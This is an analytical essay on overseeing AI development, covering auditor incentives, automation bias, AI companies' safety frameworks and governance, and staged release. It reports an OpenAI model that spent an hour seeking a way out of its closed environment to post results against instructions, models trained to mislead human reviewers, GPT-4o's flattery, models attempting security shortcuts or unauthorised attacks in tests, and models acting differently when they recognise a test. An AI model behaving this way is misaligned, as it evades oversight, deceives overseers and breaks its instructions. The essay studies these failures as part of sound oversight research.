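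The cause is also disputed. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) argued that people who choose a project keep funding it largely because they preferred it from the start. If so, replacing the person in charge helps only when the successor does not share that preference.

An AI company could still have someone new decide whether to continue after a failed safety test, but Staw's experiment is weak support for that rule. A better reason is that the person who approved the project has a career interest in its success, and there is much stronger evidence that such interests affect judgment.

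### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution, and reported the results to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

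A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who cheated. Despite these apparently strict rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

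Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system for two years. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them entered the new system, which worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
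2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the staff would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

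The checks in step 3 did not need to be frequent. An auditor who files ten false reports, each with a 20% chance of being checked, has only about an 11% chance of avoiding every check.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of these plants. The plants' auditors did not know this could happen, so the researchers could compare honest measurements with the reports produced under the old system.

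| Readings in the second year | Plant hires auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Dust levels just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust levels just below the legal limit, according to repeat readings | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Dishonest auditors were probably safer reporting readings just below the limit than very low ones, because very low readings attracted more attention.

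The last row shows how much more often readings were within the limit in the auditors' reports than in the repeat measurements. The new system reduced this false compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

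About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. The average effect is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Water pollution fell more than air pollution, and the fall in air pollution could have been chance.

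The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports mattered because the regulator had real power and acted on them, and these plants had the most to fear. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

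The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants outside the new system after the colleges checked one of their readings there. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher fees alone would have worked, since an auditor could have kept the money or passed it back to the client.

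In every other audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Preventing clients from choosing their auditors was therefore not common practice, even though it may seem obvious that this makes auditors more honest. The old system was unusually bad, so a better one would leave less to improve. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300.

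According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks in 2012, and began using them in January 2015. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. The plants pay the fixed fee. This suggests that an AI developer could pay for its own evaluation as long as it did not choose the evaluator or negotiate the price. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because it paid auditors from a central fund.

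Measurement is the biggest obstacle to copying the system for AI. Two teams can sample water from the same outlet and compare the results with an agreed legal limit. They can also run the same test on the same AI model, perhaps more consistently than they can sample water, but the test may miss the danger even when their scores agree. An accuracy bonus based on agreement would then reward both teams for the same mistake.

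Another weakness in Gujarat was that plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. An AI system might similarly behave better if it recognised a test. Unannounced visits help with factories, but an AI tester must also make the test hard for the model to recognise.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year and hundreds of similar plants, whereas an AI evaluator may need months to learn one developer's systems. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Longer assignments would save time but give the auditor and the company more opportunity to become friendly. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that even the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

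### Financial auditors

An auditor may be biased without lying for money. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a test in which 139 professional auditors from one of the largest US accounting firms judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company they were judging, and half that they had been hired by a company doing business with it. The first group was 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, although no real client or fee was involved.

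Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike (2004) compared auditors chosen by investors with auditors chosen by managers, in laboratory markets with real payments. Auditors gave in to managers less often when investors chose them. This fits the Gujarat result, although auditing in the laboratory was far simpler than auditing a company's accounts.

Bazerman and his colleagues concluded that impartiality is psychologically impossible for auditors who are closely tied to their clients. The Gujarat auditors changed their behaviour quickly when their incentives changed, so that conclusion seems too strong for work where a second measurement can expose an error. The conclusion is more plausible for judgements like those in the five ambiguous cases. Judging whether an AI company's safeguards are "adequate" is more like judging ambiguous accounts than taking a dust reading, so the choice of evaluator could matter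 even if every evaluator is honest.

### People who check machines

An independent reviewer can still fail by trusting the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces, or to stop looking because the system has raised no alarm. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students watch instruments in a simulated flight. When an automatic aid failed to flag certain events, students who had the aid missed 41% of them, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments.

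Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong suggestions from an AI system, but does not remove the problem. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

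Wrong advice from an AI can mislead even people who have had training on AI. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. A review procedure could reduce this effect by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

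AI systems' work may be harder to check if developers have trained the systems to win people's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its output. This training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. The reviewers had little time, as would anyone who had to read thousands of code changes a week.

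Reviewing large volumes of material is error-prone even when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer, because people are bad at spotting rare faults. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of AI-written code could likewise become less watchful as the code improves, and so miss a larger share of the serious faults that remain.

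Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many weapons they miss. An AI developer that planted faults in its agents' work would need to hide from reviewers which faults were planted. Someone other than the reviewers' manager would also need to choose the faults, because a manager who wanted a high detection rate could plant ones that are easy to find.

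## AI companies' internal rules and whether they held

When a tester at an AI company finds something alarming, the company's own rules determine who hears about it and whether that person can stop the work. Outsiders can do little about internal deployment because they may not know it has begun. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about their internal checks than most rivals, and both have had to apply them under commercial pressure.

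### Who decides on a launch

A board of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, but shareholders may lose money if the board delays a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each gave some power to a body whose interests differ from the shareholders'.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. It owned about 26% of the business after a reorganisation in October 2025, but it appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but most of the Foundation's other directors did when the terms took effect, so largely the same people oversaw OpenAI's safety and its profits.

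The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and under the 2023 plan it would come to elect a majority. The trust itself cannot veto a launch, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

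Both companies also have a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Under the 2025 versions, OpenAI and Anthropic divided the work like this:

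| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| Who can object | Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations | Staff and outside experts, when the company asks them |
| Who else sees the evidence | Board's safety and security committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who can reverse the decision | Board's safety and security committee | Board, through its general powers |

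OpenAI's leaders could also decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer approves training and deployment decisions and makes sure the company follows its framework. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took the post, so he had to judge the risks of research he also helped lead.

Many large companies use the Institute of Internal Auditors' three-lines model to avoid this overlap. The people who build a product manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance challenge their decisions, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

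### Internal audit and reporting channels

Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what a company would have to decide before setting one up.

An auditor would first have to choose what to audit. Tests of the models themselves give the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly as users find new ways around the safeguards. Auditors can also examine the systems around a model, such as access controls and monitoring, or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are cheap and stay valid longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written security policies when hackers broke into its systems in 2017, but it had not patched a known flaw.

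The company must also decide whether employees or outsiders do the audit work. Employees know the systems and can keep sensitive data within the company, while outsiders look more independent but need access to that data. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists. If the chief executive controlled that person's budget, the audit team would be in much the same position as NASA's safety office before the Columbia accident.

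Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents, quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks of logs and access controls, though the automated checks would also need to be checked.

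Auditors who see only a company's policies and organisation charts learn what the company intended. They need interviews and incident records to find out what its staff did, and technical data to test the safeguards. If the company withholds these, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can give only limited assurance. The proposal seems sensible, but they report no results from using it at an AI company.

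Auditors can't check everything, so companies also need staff to report problems. Anthropic lets employees anonymously report breaches of its framework to the responsible scaling officer, and sends complaints about that officer to the board. In March 2026 it published a revised policy that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

OpenAI's record shows why employees might distrust such channels. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition. Leopold Aschenbrenner said the company had warned him after he sent directors a memo about weak security, and later cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal. Legal protection for whistleblowers can help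 in such disputes, but a company also has to make it safe to raise concerns before a dispute begins.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. They had the legal authority to do so and owed no duty to investors, but they gave no examples of what he had done.

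Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors left the board.

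The crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 is weak evidence about safety decisions in particular. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had dismissed him because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one.

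If these accounts are right, the directors depended on the person they were overseeing for the facts, much as Kennedy depended on the CIA before the Bay of Pigs. They also had few powers short of their most drastic one. A board that could delay one launch, or demand test results from someone other than the chief executive, could correct him without risking the whole company. OpenAI's safety committee now has powers of this kind. Employees and investors could still defeat it by threatening to leave, especially if it did not explain its decisions.

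### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that the model had done well in automated tests and that people in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. It launched the update because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too eager to please.

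Like the Challenger engineers, the testers had a worry that they could not back with numbers. OpenAI's framework did not help them, because it covered dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks but not flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the trial results look good. This commitment would have stopped the April update if managers had followed it.

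The correction was quick because users complained in public and OpenAI still had the old model. Far fewer people would notice the same fault in a model that only the company's researchers used. If that model had already helped to train a successor, restoring the old version would not undo that training.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to stop. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, no longer contained that promise. Anthropic presented the changes as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

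Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, although it promises to follow them in some cases where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, Anthropic reasons, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

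This separation matters most for seed AI. Anthropic sets a threshold for automated AI research, which it would reach in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress would double in speed, probably because of automated research. If effective computing power had been growing ninefold a year, for example, it would now grow about 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.

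At that point, Anthropic thinks any developer should make a strong argument that its models do not have dangerous goals and that even its chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to improve its security, keep logs of all critical development work, have AI systems search those logs for problems, and publish risk reports with outside review. It does not promise to stop if it lacks such an argument.

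The old promise had an exception. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had been tested, and concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless rivals go ahead, "has not yet arisen".

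The change also came as the threshold for AI research was becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A rule that requires a pause is hard to keep if nobody can clearly tell whether its trigger has occurred, though that uncertainty is also a reason for caution.

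Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, listed version 3 among several signs that Anthropic was not living up to its stated aims. He also objected that the separate compliance framework the company had introduced alongside its policy had no binding rules on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by pointing to company decisions that had involved some sacrifice, including strict filters on biology questions, the delay of its Mythos model and support for a California safety law.

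Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will sometimes accept a loss for safety. They do not replace a rule, because a rule is most useful when leaders change or are no longer able to be careful. Anthropic's argument about competitors is still serious, because in the race models a single careful team can lose to a reckless one without making anyone safer. A better answer would be a promise to pause that takes effect once enough rivals have made the same promise. The conditional commitments in version 3 are a weak step in that direction.

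Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to pause some training in the summer of 2026. Later versions changed the thresholds for biological weapons and AI research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's review of models before internal deployment and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude's review may catch mistakes, but Claude is also the system the company is assessing.

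Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. The article is an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, so it is weak evidence for such an important claim.

### Can a revisable rule bind?

The case for changing the rules often draws on Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). Karnofsky argued that other industries took decades to learn how to manage their risks, and that AI is developing too fast for that. Nobody can gather accident statistics on systems that do not exist yet. He therefore wanted companies to publish rough rules early, try them, and improve them, as they do with their products. He wanted critics to worry less about whether a framework was rigorous and more about how often the company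 revised it and whether it resolved its open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

He is probably right that the first version of any such rule will be poor, and Anthropic's experience partly supports him. In 2024 it admitted four small breaches of its first policy, including completing a round of tests three days late and not trying hard enough in some tests to draw out what a model could do. It judged the danger minimal each time. But it dealt with three of the four partly by changing or clarifying the rule, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company that does this is learning from experience or loosening its rules for convenience.

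On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its next level of security had to protect against. Eight days later, it put that level into effect with Claude Opus 4. The company had good reason to think that no security could stop every insider, but it relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it.

Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had made similar changes and explained them less. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that made progress "substantially" faster, for example twice the rate of 2020–2024. In the next version it removed the example and the dates. xAI replaced several promises with statements that it "may" act, and released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect.

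Companies could revise their rules and still be bound by them if the rules were harder to loosen than to tighten. A company might require its trust or safety committee to approve any weaker rule, and apply that rule only to models it had not yet begun training. Stricter rules could take effect at once. Karnofsky's argument gives no reason to object to this, since a developer would learn just as much from its mistakes.

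The goals that Anthropic now sets itself are easier to verify than its thresholds, but missing one does not require the company to stop anything. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic met a goal due in January 2027, which was to build an automated system that finds ways around the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as the people it pays to look for them. This work is useful, but if Anthropic had missed the deadline, it would only have had to disclose that.

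### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best rule that any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion.

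| Area | Median | Highest company | Best rules combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The companies' rules were weakest in the areas that matter most for a seed AI. The median score for measures against losing control of a system was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Hardly any company had a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept, and all scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

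Governance should be the easiest gap to close, since banks and airlines have had risk committees and auditors for decades. Only Abu Dhabi's G42 scored well for having a risk committee of managers, and only Anthropic for having a senior officer in charge of risk.

These scores rate only what the documents say, so a company could score well on promises it ignored, or badly because its framework was vague even though its staff were careful. The criteria are also SaferAI's own, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put the two almost level. The low scores on particular points are more informative than the ranking, because anyone can read a framework and check whether it contains a promise. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's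 framework, so Anthropic's score does not reflect the removal of its pledge to pause.

Specialists largely agree on what companies should do. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 proposed practices to 92 experts, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with every proposal, and 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly than academics. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures, and the most popular were incident reporting and pre-release outside audits and risk assessments.

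Such surveys measure opinion. Before the Gujarat experiment, most experts would probably also have said that factories needed independent audits, and the factories already had formally independent auditors. Nobody has compared AI companies that follow these practices with similar companies that do not, which would be hard because there are so few frontier developers.

### "Who can say no?"

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose something simpler than a full framework. They want every company that builds or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

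- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer would include a person's name, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a power to stop that has been used or tested. A company that had never tested its power to stop would have to say so. OpenAI's board would not have met this standard before November 2023. Its power proved weak that month, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he was reinstated within five days.

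The paper's main proposal is a register of decisions. Before acting, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Afterwards it would add what happened. The public would see a summary, but objectors' names would stay confidential. Each AI agent would also have an entry, with a named owner, a one-line purpose and a date on which the agent stops unless someone renews it.

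A register would have forced a named manager to write down why the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update did not matter. That might have made the manager reconsider, but the register itself would not have blocked the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that too much personal blame can make people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who protect their record by turning away the sickest patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out.

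They also ask companies to publish how long each new generation of AI took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. If each generation took four months to build and six to review, one review team would finish two reviews in a year while the company finished three generations. Unanswered questions would pile up, and an unreviewed model might already be designing the next one. The company would also publish a rule stating which checks it must finish before it goes further.

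Rosenbacke and colleagues think that a company can take these steps alone, because publishing the numbers does not oblige it to slow down or reveal how its models work. But for the same reason, publishing them would not stop a company willing to look bad. They leave binding powers to later contracts and laws. They support the proposals with fifty older practices, from football referees to quarantine, but chose these as illustrations, so the examples show that the idea is familiar but not how often it works. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.

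The checking time would be easy to manipulate, since a company could shorten it by asking for a narrower review. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent body define what counts as a complete review, but no such body exists yet. Until one does, readers would need to see what the reviewers examined as well as how many days they took.

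## Staged development and release

A developer that cannot fully trust its own judgement can proceed in steps and learn from each one before taking the next. Staged release means making a system available to successively wider groups and deciding at each step whether to proceed or stop. For a seed AI, the steps must start before internal use.

### Five decisions

A developer decides whether to start a training run, whether to let its own staff use the resulting model, whether to open it to selected outsiders, whether to release it generally, and whether to publish its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

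OpenAI has published rules for most of these steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move. Together with the company's earlier documents, it gives roughly this picture:

| Decision | Evidence | Who decides | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
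| Start a training run | An argument that the run is safe | OpenAI staff, sometimes with the Safety Advisory Group | It can stop the run, but a thief may already have a copy |
| Use the model internally | Alignment tests (does the model do what its developers intend?) | The same | It can withdraw the model, but may miss changes the model has made |
| Open it to selected outsiders | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards | Company leaders, advised by the group | It can end access |
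| Release it generally | The same, for a much wider public | The same, though the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | It can end access, but not reverse harm already done |
| Publish the weights | Tests of a deliberately dangerous version | Company leaders, advised by the group | No |

The last row reflects OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The company first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, because an attacker with the weights could do the same.

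It is harder to tell who checks the early steps. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, gives the Safety Advisory Group a set role in deployment decisions. The November post says only that the group "may" review decisions across all the stages.

The risks of training a model are also harder to end than the risks of using it. In its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, points out that a company can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use. But once a model is trained, somebody can steal it even if nobody is using it.

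OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required most of its evidence late in the process. It set two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at the High level needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only models at the Critical level also needed them during development. OpenAI rated no model Critical until September 2026.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

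Biologists followed a similar sequence in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as adding cancer-virus genes to bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the work.

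They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to postpone the most dangerous ones. They also wanted scientists to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on walls and careful staff.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory following good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used in germ-warfare research. They banned some experiments, including the release of altered organisms into the environment, and normally limited cultures to ten litres. A committee at each institution checked the work, and the NIH could withdraw funding.

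The NIH then tested whether the fear was justified. In a P4 laboratory, its scientists Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other specialists had concluded in 1977 that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed little or no special containment.

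The historian Susan Wright later argued that commercial interest and foreign competition drove the relaxation as much as evidence did. All three probably played a part. Still, the strict rules came first, and researchers did the experiments that might have shown they were needed. It is therefore fair to expect any AI company that loosens a rule to name the result that led it to do so.

The biologists had two advantages over AI developers. They could study the danger safely inside the strictest containment, and a bacterium does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

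### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published the weights of four versions in order of size: 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

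Between steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave some universities early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible the model's texts were. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model.

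Some critics called the delay a publicity stunt. Others complained that it kept independent researchers from studying the model, and that any competent team could build its own version. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built one in August 2019 with about $50,000 worth of computing, and published the weights before OpenAI had finished its staged release.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 worked reasonably well as a way to learn, because each version was a fair guide to the next, though a sudden jump in ability between versions would have changed that. It was weaker as a safeguard, because OpenAI could not take back any version once it had published the weights. Nine months without visible misuse is also weak evidence that there was none, since text designed to pass as human is hard to detect.

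### Restricted access in 2026

Companies now mostly keep a model's weights private and control who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. They were to repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Such a stage gives defenders time as well as producing evidence, but the time is useful only if defenders can repair flaws faster than rivals can build an equivalent model.

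OpenAI put a model designed to work alone for very long periods through a stage of internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the model got round restrictions that earlier models had worked within. In one case it spent an hour looking for a way out of its closed environment so that it could post results publicly, although its instructions were to share them only within the company. Tests before internal use had not revealed this persistence.

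OpenAI withdrew the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions, because each step could look harmless on its own. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had failed. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones, so OpenAI restored limited access. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

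That is how a stage should work, but the evidence for restoring access was weak. Replaying known failures shows whether the company has fixed them, but not whether the model will fail in other ways nobody expects, as it had just done.

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

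Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks. It held its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the release began two days later. A small group of testers was to get the advanced hacking abilities first, followed by wider access for defenders. The ordinary version refused most requests to use those abilities.

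The company went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days. Part of its evidence came from very hard tasks with a tempting shortcut through the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the shortcut in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be true because the tests offered different temptations, so a release decision based on only one of them would have been much less well supported than it appeared.

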